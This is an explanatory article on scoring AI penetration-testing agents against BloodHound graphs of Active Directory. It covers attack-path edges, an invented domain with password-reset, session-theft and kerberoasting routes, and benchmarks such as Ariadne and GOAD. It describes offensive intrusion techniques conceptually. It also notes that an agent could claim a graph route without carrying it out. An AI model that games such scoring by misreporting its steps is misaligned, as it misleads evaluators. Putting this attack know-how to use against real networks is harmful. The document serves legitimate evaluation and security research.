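# Scoring AI agents against BloodHound graphs of Active Directory

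## Active Directory, BloodHound and the scoring problem

BloodHound maps a Windows network as a graph of accounts, groups, computers, logon sessions and permissions. These networks run on Active Directory, Microsoft's directory service, which keeps the record of a network's users and machines and checks who may log on where. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, search the graph for routes from an ordinary account to full administrative control. Defenders search for the same routes to close them. AI agents now carry out such attacks too, in isolated test networks, and the graph of the network under attack is an obvious candidate for an answer key when scoring an agent's moves. Whether it can serve as one depends on what an edge in the graph means and how it got there.

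### Domains, accounts and credentials

A domain is a group of accounts and computers that share one directory and one set of administrators. Domain controllers are the servers that store the directory and check logons against it, so whoever controls a domain controller controls the domain. Large organisations often run several domains. A forest is a set of domains that trust one another's logons by default. Administrators can set up a trust between two forests so that a user from one can reach machines in the other.

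Accounts belong to people, computers and services. A database server, for instance, often runs under its own account. Administrators put accounts in groups so that they can grant a right once instead of to each account separately, and one group can be a member of another. Members of the Domain Admins group control every account and computer in the domain, so membership is the usual goal in attack tests.

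A permission is a right over an object in the directory, such as the right to reset a user's password or add members to a group. Each object has a list of who holds which rights over it. Windows computers also have local groups, and a member of a computer's local Administrators group controls that computer even if the account has no special privileges in the domain.

A credential is anything that lets its holder act as an account, such as a password, a password hash (the scrambled form that Windows keeps), a ticket or a certificate. A session is a user's logon on a computer. Sessions matter to an attacker because they can leave credentials on the computer.

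*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), a Microsoft Research paper, traced how an attacker can move from one computer to others under Kerberos, the protocol a domain uses to check identities. When Alice logs on, her computer uses her password to get a ticket-granting ticket from the domain controller, and stores the ticket so that she doesn't have to enter her password again. Each time she opens a file on another machine, her computer uses that ticket to get a service ticket that works only for that machine. Whoever takes over Alice's computer can use the stored ticket to act as Alice anywhere on the network. If Alice administers other machines, the attacker can take those over next, find other users' tickets there, and repeat the process. The attacker is using the authority the domain gave the computer to act for its user, not exploiting a flaw in Kerberos.

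Control can also spread without any session. For example, a helpdesk worker with the right to reset a colleague's password can use it to log on as that colleague. Help Net Security's *Active Directory control*, a 2021 overview, also describes passwords that administrators have left in SYSVOL, a folder that domain controllers share with the whole domain, and service accounts whose passwords an attacker can crack. According to the overview, such openings persist because there are thousands of users and administrators can't easily see who holds which rights. Administrators make mistakes, such as giving every user in the domain local administrator rights on a machine, and the mistakes pile up.

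### From Heat-ray to BloodHound

Dunagan and colleagues named the process an identity snowball attack and represented it as a graph whose nodes were machines, accounts and security groups. A directed edge meant that the node at its start could control the node at its end. The four types of edge ran from a machine to an account that had logged in to it, from an account to a group it belonged to, from an account to a machine it administered, and from a group to a machine its members administered. A path from one node to another meant that an attacker who held the first could also take the second.

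Heat-ray was designed for defence. Each edge in its graph corresponded to a setting that an administrator could change. Heat-ray looked for a small set of edges whose removal would split the graph into large separate pieces, then proposed the corresponding changes and learned from the administrator's answers which kinds were acceptable. It was tested in a single organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, where an attacker who compromised almost any machine could go on to compromise many others. The proposed changes reduced by 96% the number of machines from which a large-scale attack could start.

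Two of Heat-ray's simplifications suit a defender better than an evaluator. Dunagan and colleagues acknowledged that a firewall or segmented network might block a particular step, but they kept the edge because they thought it unsafe to count on that. They also discarded login times, assuming as a worst case that people log in to the same machines repeatedly. Overstating the danger wastes a little of a defender's effort on edges that nobody could have used, but it may lead an evaluator to mark an agent down for declining a step that was never open to it.

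BloodHound came out of penetration testing. Robbins and Vazarkar (2016) presented *Six Degrees of Domain Admin* with Will Schroeder at the hacker conference DEF CON on 6 August 2016. All three were penetration testers at the security firm Veris Group, and they had given a version with BloodHound in its title three days earlier, as the programme entry for BSidesLV's *Six Degrees of Domain Admin* (2016) shows. The DEF CON talk described how testers then gathered credentials, checked which systems those credentials opened, moved there, and repeated the process. Testers could see the full route only afterwards, and it might not have been the shortest. The speakers' remedy was "derivative admin", the chaining of administrative rights. If Bob is an administrator on Steve's computer and Steve is an administrator on Mary's, Bob is in effect an administrator on Mary's.

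The example relies on the unstated assumption that Steve logs on to his own computer and leaves a usable credential there. BloodHound now represents that assumption as a separate edge, and much of the difficulty in scoring comes from it.

The security company SpecterOps now maintains BloodHound, and the graph covers more than Active Directory. *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026), a product announcement by a SpecterOps executive, lists Microsoft's cloud directory Entra ID, Okta, GitHub, Jamf and Amazon Web Services among the systems that the commercial edition covers. The ranges (isolated networks built for attack tests) relevant here are traditional Windows domains, so the Active Directory part of the graph is the relevant one.

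### How SharpHound collects the data

BloodHound gets its Active Directory data from a companion program, SharpHound. SharpHound runs under an account on the network, queries the directory and the computers, and writes the results to files that BloodHound merges into its database. The graph's contents therefore depend on which account ran SharpHound, in which mode and when.

SharpHound collects much of the data from a domain controller, including group memberships, trusts, permissions on directory objects and the configuration of certificate services. According to SpecterOps' *SharpHound Data Collection and Permissions*, any account that can log on to the domain can read almost all of this by default. The rest comes from individual computers. On Windows 10 version 1607, Windows Server 2016 and later versions, SharpHound by default needs administrator rights on a computer to list the members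 of its local groups. It needs similar rights to list who is logged on.

SharpHound's default collection covers the directory and tries to collect local groups and sessions from every Windows computer in the domain, while SpecterOps's DCOnly mode queries only the domain controller. DCOnly can sometimes work out local administrators from centrally set policy, but it collects no sessions. An evaluator who owns the range can collect everything, but an agent that starts from one ordinary account and runs SharpHound itself will usually get a less complete graph, so the two graphs may show different routes.

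They may also differ on which route matters most. In an example from SpecterOps' *Privileged Collection in SharpHound*, the directory data alone puts the greatest risk in one tree of attack paths. Local group data then shows that Authenticated Users has local administrator rights on a computer in the other tree. That group includes every user and computer in the domain and in the domains it trusts, so this one addition moves the greatest risk to the other tree.

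Even a complete collection contains inferences. To use Remote Desktop on a machine, an ordinary user must belong to the machine's Remote Desktop Users group and hold a separate logon right. Earlier versions of SharpHound checked only the membership, and BloodHound assumed the user had the right. Later versions also check the logon right, which only a local administrator can read. A CanRDP edge can therefore rest on different evidence in graphs from different years, so evaluators would do well to publish the collector's version with their scores.

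Memberships and permissions rarely change during a test, but people log on and off daily, so session data goes out of date sooner. SpecterOps therefore provides a mode that repeats session collection, for two hours by default.

### Edges and paths

Every edge in the graph points in the direction of attack or privilege. For example, a MemberOf edge goes from a user to a group because the user has the group's rights. BloodHound has more than fifty types of Active Directory edge that an attacker can travel along, and most of those that come up in tests fall into five families.

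| Family | Examples | What the edge means |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | MemberOf | The member has the rights of the group. |
| Permission | ForceChangePassword, AddMember, GenericAll | The holder can reset a password without knowing the old one, add members to a group, or (GenericAll) do anything to the object. |
| Machine access | AdminTo, CanRDP, CanPSRemote | The holder administers the computer, or can log on to it or run commands on it remotely. |
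| Session | HasSession | The user was logged on to the computer at the time of collection, so whoever controls the computer may be able to act as the user. |
| Certificate | ADCSESC1, ADCSESC3, GoldenCert | A weakness in certificate services, or control of them, lets the holder obtain or forge a certificate and log on with it as someone else. |

The HasSession edge runs from the computer to the user because an attacker who controls the computer gains the user's account.

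Some relationships in the database are real but give no control by themselves. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* illustrates this with two permissions, GetChanges and GetChangesAll. An account that holds both over a domain can copy password data from it as another domain controller would, but neither permission is enough alone. BloodHound stores each permission as a non-traversable edge, adds a traversable edge called DCSync when an account has both, and uses only traversable edges to find paths. An evaluator who exports the whole database and treats every edge as a possible move would therefore accept moves that give no control.

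A user names a start node and a destination, and BloodHound searches the database for the shortest path between them. A path of length *k* from *s* to *t* is a sequence of nodes *v*₀, *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ, where *v*₀ = *s*, *v*ₖ = *t*, and a traversable edge leads from each node to the next. The distance *d*(*s*, *t*) is the smallest such *k*. Every edge counts as one, so a group membership, which takes an attacker no effort to use, adds as much length as stealing a credential from a guarded server. Users can exclude edge types from the search, and if they want more than the shortest path, they can write their own queries in Cypher, a language for graph databases.

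### What an evaluator wants from the graph

The range that appears most often in this literature is Game of Active Directory (GOAD), which the security firm Orange Cyberdefense maintains and distributes for free. The full version has five Windows machines in three domains and two forests, with many planted weaknesses that let an attacker practise moving between accounts, between domains and across a forest trust.

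Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, used GOAD to test an early agent built on large language models. In this "assumed breach" test, the agent started inside the network, on the assumption that a real attacker will eventually get in, and tried to gain control of the domain. Happe and Cito claimed to be the first to demonstrate a fully autonomous LLM-based system compromising accounts in a realistic Active Directory testbed. They evaluated the agent's behavior by reviewing its execution traces, comparing its actions with MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalogue of attack techniques), and drawing on the opinions of professional penetration testers.

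Expert reading of that sort is slow, and two experts may disagree. A BloodHound graph of the same range takes little effort to produce and gives the same answer each time, so automatic scoring is attractive, hop by hop if necessary. But "scoring against the graph" can mean several things, and each requires the graph to have different strengths.

An evaluator may want to verify a step that an agent reports. If the agent reports that it reset a user's password and now controls the account, the evaluator checks that the graph has an edge for this. The edges need to be correct for this check, but missing edges do little harm if the agent never tried to use them.

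Judging an agent's choice is more demanding. If an agent held three credentials and used one, deciding whether it chose sensibly requires a graph that contains the alternatives and a measure for comparing them. BloodHound supplies path length for this comparison.

An evaluator may also want to use the graph to determine which routes exist, for example to report that an agent found two of the five routes to Domain Admins, or that it failed on a network where success was possible. The graph has to be complete for this, because a single missing edge can make the count wrong.

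### An example network

A small invented domain shows how these demands come apart. The agent's foothold, meaning the account it controls at the start, belongs to an employee, Ana. The goal is Domain Admins, and there are three ways to get there:

- **Route A:** Ana MemberOf Helpdesk; Helpdesk ForceChangePassword Ben; Ben MemberOf Identity Team; Identity Team GenericAll Domain Admins.
- **Route B:** Ana AdminTo WS2; WS2 HasSession Dora; Dora MemberOf Domain Admins.
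- **Route C:** the service account svc-sql has a crackable password and belongs to Domain Admins.

On Route A, the agent uses Ana's helpdesk rights to reset Ben's password, logs on as Ben, and uses the Identity Team's full control over Domain Admins to add an account to that group. This route has four edges but requires only two changes, because the memberships require no action. On Route B, the agent uses Ana's administrator rights on the workstation WS2 to obtain a credential that Dora's session left there, then acts as Dora, who is already a domain administrator.

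BloodHound would return Route B as the shortest path from Ana to Domain Admins, because it has three edges and Route A has four. If the search excludes HasSession edges, Route A becomes the shortest. The same happens if the evaluator collected data in DCOnly mode or while Dora was logged off, because the edge from WS2 to Dora would be missing. So an agent that takes Route A has chosen either the shortest or the second-shortest recorded route, depending on how and when the evaluator ran SharpHound.

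A three-edge route is not obviously better than a four-edge one, either. Route A changes Ben's password, and Ben will notice when he next tries to log on. Route B doesn't change Dora's password, but it works only if she has a usable credential on WS2 when the agent arrives. A human tester would weigh these two drawbacks against each other, but path length reflects neither.

Route C is only partly on the graph. The graph includes svc-sql and its edge to Domain Admins, but no edge from Ana to svc-sql. Any user in a domain can request a service ticket for a service account. Part of that ticket is encrypted with a key derived from the account's password, so an attacker can test password guesses against it offline. Whether this works depends on how guessable the password is, which the directory doesn't record. BloodHound draws no edge for this step because it depends on a property of the account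 rather than a relationship between two accounts.

Agents take such steps outside this example too. In a run that Happe and Cito chose to illustrate their agent, the agent obtained material encrypted with a user's password from the domain controller, cracked the password, and took over the account. An evaluator who had only the graph's edges could not have matched this to any of them. In the invented domain, an agent that takes Route C still ends up in Domain Admins. The evaluator must choose whether to follow the graph and give the step no credit, add an edge from Ana to svc-sql before the test begins, or score what the agent reached instead of its route.

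## The case for scoring agents directly against the graph

In the simplest method, the evaluator fixes one BloodHound graph before the test, the reference graph, and credits a step only if that graph has an edge for it. Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne (2024) of MITRE, the research organisation behind ATT&CK, presented an early version of this idea in *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. In their test, BloodHound Equivalency, a program generated a random Active Directory graph, and BloodHound ran twelve of its ready-made queries on it. Language models received a plain-English description of each query and had to extract the same information from the same database. The researchers treated BloodHound's answer as the ground truth and counted the nodes that each model's answer shared with it.

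The models in that test answered questions about a network but did not attack it. Advocates of direct scoring would apply the same principle to an attack.

### The argument for a computed answer key

Two evaluators who load the same SharpHound files into the same version of BloodHound get the same edges and the same shortest distances. If they disagree about a score, they can rerun the query. The professional testers Happe and Cito consulted had to read an agent's traces and form an opinion. The graph also relies partly on expert opinion, because BloodHound's developers decided which permissions amount to control, but they did so before the test and without knowing which agent would benefit.

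The graph also contains routes that a range's designer may have overlooked. Someone who built the invented domain around Dora's session on WS2 might write down Route B as the solution and forget about Ana's helpdesk rights. An agent that reached Domain Admins by Route A would then be marked as failing. With the graph as the reference, both routes count, as does any other that BloodHound finds.

An evaluator can quickly replace a graph, which helps against memorisation. Walkthroughs of GOAD are public, so a model may have been trained on one. In a talk, Grace, Wendiggensen and Caldwell described a generator that rebuilds a modified GOAD with new domains, machines, identities and credentials so that a model can't succeed by repeating a published attack. Generating a graph with no machines behind it is even quicker, and the evaluator can recompute the answer key each time.

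Checking a path against a graph also needs no language model as judge. In *Don't ask the model if the agent did its job*, the security vendor Strike reported that its agents' logs had a median length of 6,024 lines and that almost none fitted into the judging model's input. After trimming, the model received 46 of 624 megabytes, or 7.4% of the text. These are one vendor's logs, and a model with a larger input limit would have received more. A path checker avoids the problem because it only compares a short list of names with a database.

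### Scoring hop by hop

On a live range, the procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the range. Fix who has logged on where, stop scheduled changes, and save a snapshot of every machine so that each run starts from the same state.
2. Run SharpHound with administrator rights on every machine, load the results into BloodHound, and keep a copy of the graph along with the version numbers of both programs.
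3. Compute the shortest distance from the foothold to the goal, and list the alternative routes up to a chosen length. Without a limit, the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.
4. Write the agent's route as a list of hops and look up each hop in the graph.
5. Report whether the whole route is valid, where it first breaks if it isn't, and how much longer it is than the shortest route.

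A claimed route is a sequence *v*₀, *r*₁, *v*₁, …, *r*ₖ, *v*ₖ, where *r*ᵢ is the type of edge the agent claims to have used from *v*ᵢ₋₁ to *v*ᵢ. Hop *i* is valid if the reference graph has a traversable edge of that type from *v*ᵢ₋₁ to *v*ᵢ. The route is valid if it starts at the foothold *s*, ends at the goal *t*, and has only valid hops. Its excess length is *k* − *d*(*s*, *t*), which is zero for a shortest route.

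Applied to the invented domain, the procedure gives these results:

| Claimed route | Reference graph with sessions | Reference graph without sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 4 of 4 hops valid, excess length 1 | 4 of 4 hops valid, excess length 0 |
| Route B | 3 of 3 hops valid, excess length 0 | 2 of 3 hops valid, breaks between WS2 and Dora |

Without session data, two of Route B's three hops are still valid, but the agent gets credit only for reaching WS2. Dora is a member of Domain Admins, but that doesn't help an agent that hasn't gained her account. The share of valid hops therefore overstates how far a broken route gets, and the number of hops before the first break is a better measure. The same lookup catches invented edges. If an agent claims that Helpdesk can reset Dora's password, the route breaks there, because Helpdesk has that right only over Ben.

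For an unfinished attack, the evaluator can measure the remaining distance to the target. With sessions in the graph, Ben and WS2 are both two edges from Domain Admins, so an agent that stops after resetting Ben's password scores the same as one that stops after taking over WS2. Nobody has to write intermediate goals for this, but the number of edges doesn't always match the number of actions. A group membership adds an edge but requires no action, while other edges can require more than one. According to SpecterOps' *An Ace Up the Sleeve*, a white paper on directory permissions, the WriteOwner right lets its holder change an object's owner, and the owner has complete control of the object. An attacker with WriteOwner has to take ownership of the object before using that control, but a path search counts only one edge.

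Step 4 is the hardest on a live range, because agents there run commands rather than name edges. The evaluator can ask the agent to submit its route in BloodHound's terms, which keeps the check mechanical. But an agent that had read the graph could then submit Route A and get full marks without ever resetting a password. To rule this out, the evaluator needs evidence from the machines, such as a logon by Ben's account after the reset. If a person or a language model extracts the hops from the agent's log instead, the evaluator is relying on a judge again.

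### The Ariadne benchmark

*Ariadne*, a small open-source benchmark developed by the GitHub user Crepco, scored agents hop by hop on graphs that had no network behind them. It tested whether a language-model agent could find a path to Domain Admins on its own, and how the agent compared with BloodHound.

A program generates a synthetic graph in BloodHound's format and loads it into Neo4j, a graph database. The agent starts from a low-privilege account and never sees the whole graph as text. It has six tools, which let it search for a node, list a node's outgoing edges, list its incoming edges, read its properties, check whether a chain of edges connects two nodes, and verify a proposed path. The agent reasons about what to look up, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. It then submits an ordered list of names, and a scoring program checks every hop.

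Crepco made edges only of the relationships that BloodHound's classic path query follows, such as MemberOf, GenericAll and ForceChangePassword. Other attack steps appear as properties of nodes, and the agent has to infer them. There are four kinds:

- cracking a service account's password, known as kerberoasting
- abusing a computer with unconstrained delegation, a setting that lets it act for users who connect to it
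- exploiting ESC1, a weakness in certificate services
- using an exposed credential

The scoring program accepts an inferred step only if the node's properties justify it. Route C in the invented domain would pass under these rules, because the hop from Ana to svc-sql counts as an inferred step and the hop from svc-sql to Domain Admins is an ordinary membership. At two hops, Route C would be shorter than the shortest path BloodHound returns.

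Crepco tested two OpenAI models on graphs of two sizes, with ten planted and three random starting points in each, for 26 attempts per model.

| Model | Scored runs | Correct | Average tool calls | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 11 | 11 (100%) | 5.2 | $0.031 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 26 | 20 (76.9%) | 6.7 | $0.002 |
| Both | 37 | 31 (83.8%) | | |

The agents found thirty real paths, and every one was the shortest available. None of their submitted paths contained an invented hop. The agents also solved ten of the twelve cases that needed an inferred step.

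The absence of invented hops is less impressive than it looks, because Ariadne requires the agent to run its path through the verification tool before finishing and repair any hop that fails. The tool applies the same test as the final score, so an agent can invent edges along the way without any of them appearing in the result, as long as it keeps repairing the path. Crepco credits this self-checking with eliminating hallucinated hops and raising the success rate on inferred-step cases from 33% to 83%. A rise that large suggests that the agents often had the path wrong at first.

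Attackers also get feedback from real networks, since a password reset either works or doesn't. But they get it only after each action, and a failed attempt may alert a defender. No service on a Windows network will confirm a complete route to Domain Admins in advance.

The perfect score for gpt-4o comes from only 11 of its 26 attempts. The other 15 ended in credit or rate-limit errors at the company that provided access to the model, and Crepco dropped them instead of counting them as misses. That is fair to the model, and Crepco warns readers not to treat 100% as a calibrated rate. Even if the 11 runs were independent, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval would be about 72%, which is below gpt-4o-mini's observed score. If the credit ran out partway through, the completed runs would cover only the earliest cases, so the two models may not have faced equally hard sets.

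Ariadne is one person's project, and its documentation has some inconsistencies. It gives the number of tools as four, five and six in different places, and the list of limitations still describes an experiment with a single model. All the graphs come from one generator.

Both models also date from 2024. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) tested nine much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra, on a live copy of GOAD, covering 14 categories of attack technique and seven multi-stage chains. The models did substantially better inside dos Santos's attack framework than without it, though dos Santos developed the framework, so the result is not independent evidence. Since gpt-4o already solved every case it completed, models this new would probably all score close to 100% on Ariadne, and the benchmark would barely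 distinguish them.

Crepco says the ten inferred-step successes beat BloodHound, because the baseline path query finds nothing in those cases. That baseline is narrower than BloodHound. SpecterOps (2025) lists certificate services among the areas BloodHound now covers, and the current version draws an ADCSESC1 edge for the weakness that Ariadne stores as a property. The claim therefore holds for certificates only within Ariadne's simplified graph. It is sounder for kerberoasting, but those successes are harder to score on a live range. Crepco's generator labels certain service accounts as crackable, and a real directory has no such label. An evaluator who wanted to credit Route C on a live range would have to add the label, which already means extending the graph.

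### Reading a graph and breaking into a network

Ariadne gives some evidence that a language model can read an attack graph. The agents followed edges in the right direction, combined them with properties, and assembled complete routes from a few lookups. This skill is useful to analysts, and SpecterOps' *BloodHound MCP, One Year Later* (2026) describes an effort to let a model query BloodHound for them. The developer found that a long list of similar tools used up the model's context (the text it can work with at once) and made the model more likely to pick the wrong tool. Ariadne largely avoids that problem because it has six clearly different tools.

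Models do worse when they have to write the queries themselves. Nguyen and Vu (2026), in *Toward Human-Aware Active Directory Defense with Fine-Tuned LLMs*, gave the open-weight model Mixtral ten questions from MITRE's BloodHound Equivalency test on each of five synthetic graphs. They scored each query by running it and comparing the objects it returned with those from a correct query. Training the model on 2,768 examples raised the share of queries with valid syntax from 80% to 94%, but raised the share of correct answers only from 34% to 42%. Some queries searched for names containing "Domain Admin" instead of following group membership, so they could miss accounts that held the privilege through a nested group.

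These graphs had at most 100 nodes. The answer key was computed, but Nguyen and Vu chose the pass mark, following MITRE in counting an answer as correct if it contained at least half of the right objects. They acknowledge that this may overstate how useful the answers are, since a list of domain administrators could omit nearly half of them and still pass. Ariadne is stricter because one bad hop fails the whole path.

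An intrusion requires much that Ariadne doesn't test. On Route B, an Ariadne agent would get credit for naming Dora after WS2. On a real network, it would have to run code on WS2, find a credential that still worked, and use it from a suitable machine. It might choose the wrong tool, mistype a domain name, or misread an error message. It would also have to discover the accounts and permissions that Ariadne's database contains from the start. And because the agent submits only names, its path could pass even if it had misunderstood what an edge allowed it to do. An agent could therefore score high on Ariadne and fail completely on a live range. An agent with a low score might still succeed there, because it can get into Domain Admins one step at a time without planning a full route.

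### Synthetic graphs and their realism

Scores on a synthetic graph apply to real networks only to the extent that the graph resembles one. Organisations keep their directory data confidential, so researchers mostly rely on generators. Two common ones are DBCreator, from BloodHound's developers, and ADSimulator, both of which produce graphs that don't correspond to an actual network.

Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen (2024) argued in *ADSynth* that these generators assign permissions at random, which no real organisation does. Their generator is based on Microsoft's advice on organising a directory. It sorts accounts and machines into tiers, with the accounts that control the whole directory at the top, business servers below them, and ordinary users and workstations at the bottom. Administrators get rights over their own tier and those below it. Users log on to machines in their own tier and sometimes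 in a higher one.

ADSynth then adds mistakes by creating sessions for privileged users on lower-tier machines and giving some ordinary users rights over higher-tier machines. Two settings control the number of mistakes, so an evaluator can generate a secure network or a vulnerable one. ADSynth produced a 100,000-node graph in about 21 seconds and a million-node graph in just over four minutes. ADSimulator took about 31 minutes for 100,000 nodes, and DBCreator couldn't produce a graph of that size.

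Nguyen and colleagues checked the realism of their graphs against the Active Directory of a university, which had about 100,000 nodes and 1.2 million edges. The graph ADSynth generated on its secure setting was similar in several respects. Its density, the share of all possible edges that exist, was 0.00012, compared with 0.00008 in the real graph. The user with the most sessions had about 20 in both. Both also had a few choke points, nodes that lie on a large share of the shortest paths to Domain Admins. Some choke points in the synthetic graph lay on more than 80% of these paths, while the busiest nodes in DBCreator and ADSimulator graphs lay on only 20% to 40%.

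The distribution of sessions did not match. In the secure ADSynth graph, each of the 30 users with the most sessions had more than 17, while many of the top 30 at the university had fewer than two. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the variety of jobs at a university, which ADSynth doesn't model, and they left the correction for later work. The mismatch matters for agent tests because routes like Route B depend on session edges. The comparison also covers only one university, and a bank or a hospital may look different.

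Only about 0.02% of regular users in the secure graph had any path to Domain Admins, which is close to the university's figure. Among roughly 30,000 users, that is about six people. An agent starting from a random account in such a network would almost always face an impossible task, so an evaluator has to choose or plant starting points that have a route, as Crepco did for ten of the thirteen in each graph. The test's difficulty then depends heavily on the planted routes, even if the rest of the network is realistic.

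Results on crude graphs can be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues ran GoodHound, a tool that finds the edges a defender should remove first, on graphs of about 100,000 nodes. To eliminate the shortest attack paths, the defender had to remove about 600 edges on the ADSimulator graph but only 29 on the secure ADSynth graph, which was similar to the result for the university. Two algorithms for blocking attack paths ran normally on the ADSimulator graph but stopped with errors on both the ADSynth graph and the real one. An agent that searches the same graphs could be just as sensitive to their structure as these defensive tools.

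Researchers still use the older generators and patch their weaknesses. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, a 2026 thesis, uses DBCreator and ADSimulator graphs with up to 137,207 nodes and 1.4 million edges, some with real session data in place of random sessions. It keeps only AdminTo, HasSession and MemberOf edges, so Route A, which depends on ForceChangePassword and GenericAll, would disappear from such a graph. The generators also produce only a snapshot. *Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys* (2024) makes sessions change over time by replacing the generated ones with sessions from real authentication records.

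BadBlood instead fills a real Active Directory domain with thousands of users, groups, computers and permissions. According to SourceForge's *BadBlood*, a description of the tool, the objects and permissions differ on every run. An evaluator can run SharpHound on this domain, and the permissions work as they would in any other. But a script can create only directory accounts for computers, not the computers themselves, so nobody can log on to them and SharpHound finds no sessions. The developer claims in Secframe's *BadBlood* that the result is similar to a real-world domain, but gives no measurements there. Nguyen and colleagues are sceptical of BadBlood too, though they tested only DBCreator and ADSimulator against the university's data.

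Developers can use some generators to train agents as well as test them. Dreadnode's *Worlds*, for example, creates synthetic networks of machines, accounts and vulnerabilities, then samples attack paths through them. If an agent has trained on paths from one generator, an evaluator would do better to test it on graphs from another, because the score may otherwise reflect familiarity with the first generator's patterns.

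### From a known graph to a working range

A range can also be built from an existing graph. *LudusHound* (David, 2025) presents a tool that rebuilds a working Active Directory network from BloodHound data. The tool reads the accounts, groups, permissions, trusts and relationships, and works out what each computer does. It then writes a configuration that another program, Ludus, uses to create the virtual machines, which takes a couple of hours. For a large network, the user can export a single attack path from BloodHound and rebuild only the objects on it.

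David, a consultant at SpecterOps, built LudusHound for testers and defenders, but it would also suit direct scoring well, because the evaluator would know the routes before building the range and could test the agent on real machines. However, LudusHound doesn't yet reproduce certificate services, and David reports occasional deployment errors that usually go away on a second try. The user also chooses which computers to create as live machines, and a session on any other computer would appear in the original graph as an edge that no agent could use. An evaluator should therefore run SharpHound again on the finished range and score against the new graph.

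SpecterOps also sells ready-made ranges for testing AI agents. On its product page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the company promises dozens of scenarios with "known completion paths" and says an agent may use any method to complete them. In a testimonial on the page, the UK's AI Security Institute credits SpecterOps with designing and building the ranges for the institute's research on multi-step attacks.

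SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, advertises known paths as a feature, which gives some support to fixing a reference in advance. But this is sales material, and SpecterOps doesn't say on the page that BloodHound's output is the scoring key. In a datasheet for the same product, it offers quantitative metrics and qualitative assessment by experts but doesn't explain how it calculates a score. SpecterOps bases the scenarios on attacks its staff have carried out in clients' networks, so a known path may well include steps for which BloodHound has no edge.

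## The case for adding to the graph before scoring

An agent makes progress when it breaks into a server through an unpatched flaw or finds an administrator's password in a text file, but BloodHound has no edge for either step. One answer is to keep BloodHound's edges as a sound record of who holds which rights, and to add the missing steps before the test begins. SpecterOps' glossary supports this, since it describes BloodHound's main goal as mapping attack paths that rely on identity, or on an account or computer that has already logged on. Software flaws and stray passwords fall outside that goal because they are often how an attacker first gets an identity.

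In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) of the Singapore Armed Forces tested two agents on a network of 46 machines built for a large cyber defence exercise. The agents were Cochise, which Happe and Cito had tested on GOAD, and OpenHands, a general coding agent. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and each had three runs. Cochise never got past reconnaissance. OpenHands broke in on every run by exploiting known software flaws, but never moved on to another machine. Both agents would score zero for distance covered on a BloodHound graph, because no BloodHound edge represents that kind of break-in.

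### What a default collection leaves out

The list of traversable edges that SpecterOps published in March 2026 includes no edges for software flaws, stray or reused passwords, network reachability, or links between databases, for reasons that vary by case.

BloodHound's record of a computer comes largely from the directory. As SpecterOps documents, it includes the operating system and the last logon but no list of installed updates. Zerologon, a flaw disclosed in 2020, let anyone with network access to an unpatched domain controller take control of it. The graph is the same whether or not the controller is patched, so BloodHound cannot use it to draw an edge for this attack.

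Local privilege escalation, which means going from an ordinary user on a machine to its administrator, is missing because the graph represents each computer as a single node. An agent that gets into a web server under a low-privileged service account and then makes itself administrator stays on the same node, so there is no edge to draw. A CanRDP edge gives an ordinary logon on a computer, but the HasSession edges that leave the computer need administrator rights there, so even a recorded path that uses one after the other contains an escalation that the graph doesn't show.

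Passwords in files are missing from the graph because SharpHound doesn't search the contents of shared folders, which testers do with other tools. *ADPathFinder*, an introduction by the security firm NetSPI to a tool of that name, describes what one of them typically finds: a password list from 2019, a script with credentials for a machine that no longer exists, and a configuration file with the password of a low-privileged account. A password found this way therefore justifies an edge only if someone has checked that it still works.

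Local administrator accounts belong to individual machines, not the domain, so the directory doesn't record whether two machines share a local administrator password. An attacker who extracts the password hash from one machine can often use it on every other machine set up from the same template. BloodHound records whether a computer uses LAPS, a Microsoft system that gives each machine its own random password, but this property doesn't show whether a machine without LAPS shares its password with any others.

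The directory gives BloodHound no basis for adding an edge when a password is weak, as with svc-sql on Route C, but BloodHound does store properties that mark accounts as open to guessing. According to SpecterOps' *User*, a page on the properties of user nodes, these include an account's service principal names, which mark it as a service account, and whether it can skip pre-authentication, a check that normally comes before the domain controller sends encrypted material. Another property marks accounts that are allowed to have no password, though SpecterOps cautions that such an account may still have one.

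BloodHound excludes some steps that depend on a weak password but includes others. The WriteSPN edge shows that one account can add a service principal name to another. As SpecterOps explains, this lets the attacker kerberoast the target, so the edge is useful only if the target's password can be cracked. An evaluator who scores directly against the graph would credit a WriteSPN step against an account with a long random password, but not Route C against an account with a guessable one.

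The graph omits network reachability. An AdminTo edge records that an account has administrator rights on a machine, but not whether the agent can connect to it from its current position. Adding firewall rules would put conditions on existing edges instead of creating new ones. The graph also has no node for an attacker who has a network connection but no account. Responder, a tool that tricks nearby machines into sending it their logon attempts, works from that position, so an edge for it would have no starting node.

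Applications keep their own lists of users. Microsoft's SQL Server, for example, has logins that can impersonate other logins, and it can store a link to a second server along with the credentials for using it. SharpHound queries domain controllers and Windows, but not the databases running on Windows. BloodHound has a built-in SQLAdmin edge for administrators' access to a database server, but none for impersonation or linked servers.

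### Recent additions to BloodHound

Any such catalogue needs a date, because SpecterOps keeps shortening it by adding edges. Attacks on certificate services were well known before BloodHound had edges for them. SpecterOps' *ADCS Attack Paths in BloodHound* (2024) attributes the delay to the complexity of certificate services, which made simple edges hard to design. The ADCSESC1 and GoldenCert edges entered early access on 4 January 2024, according to SpecterOps' *BloodHound (v5.4.0)* (2024). Six weeks later, SpecterOps' *BloodHound v5.6.0 Release Notes* (2024) announced certificate paths for all users and added coverage of ESC3, ESC6a, ESC9a and ESC10a. ESC13 followed on 9 May in SpecterOps' *BloodHound (v5.9.0)* (2024).

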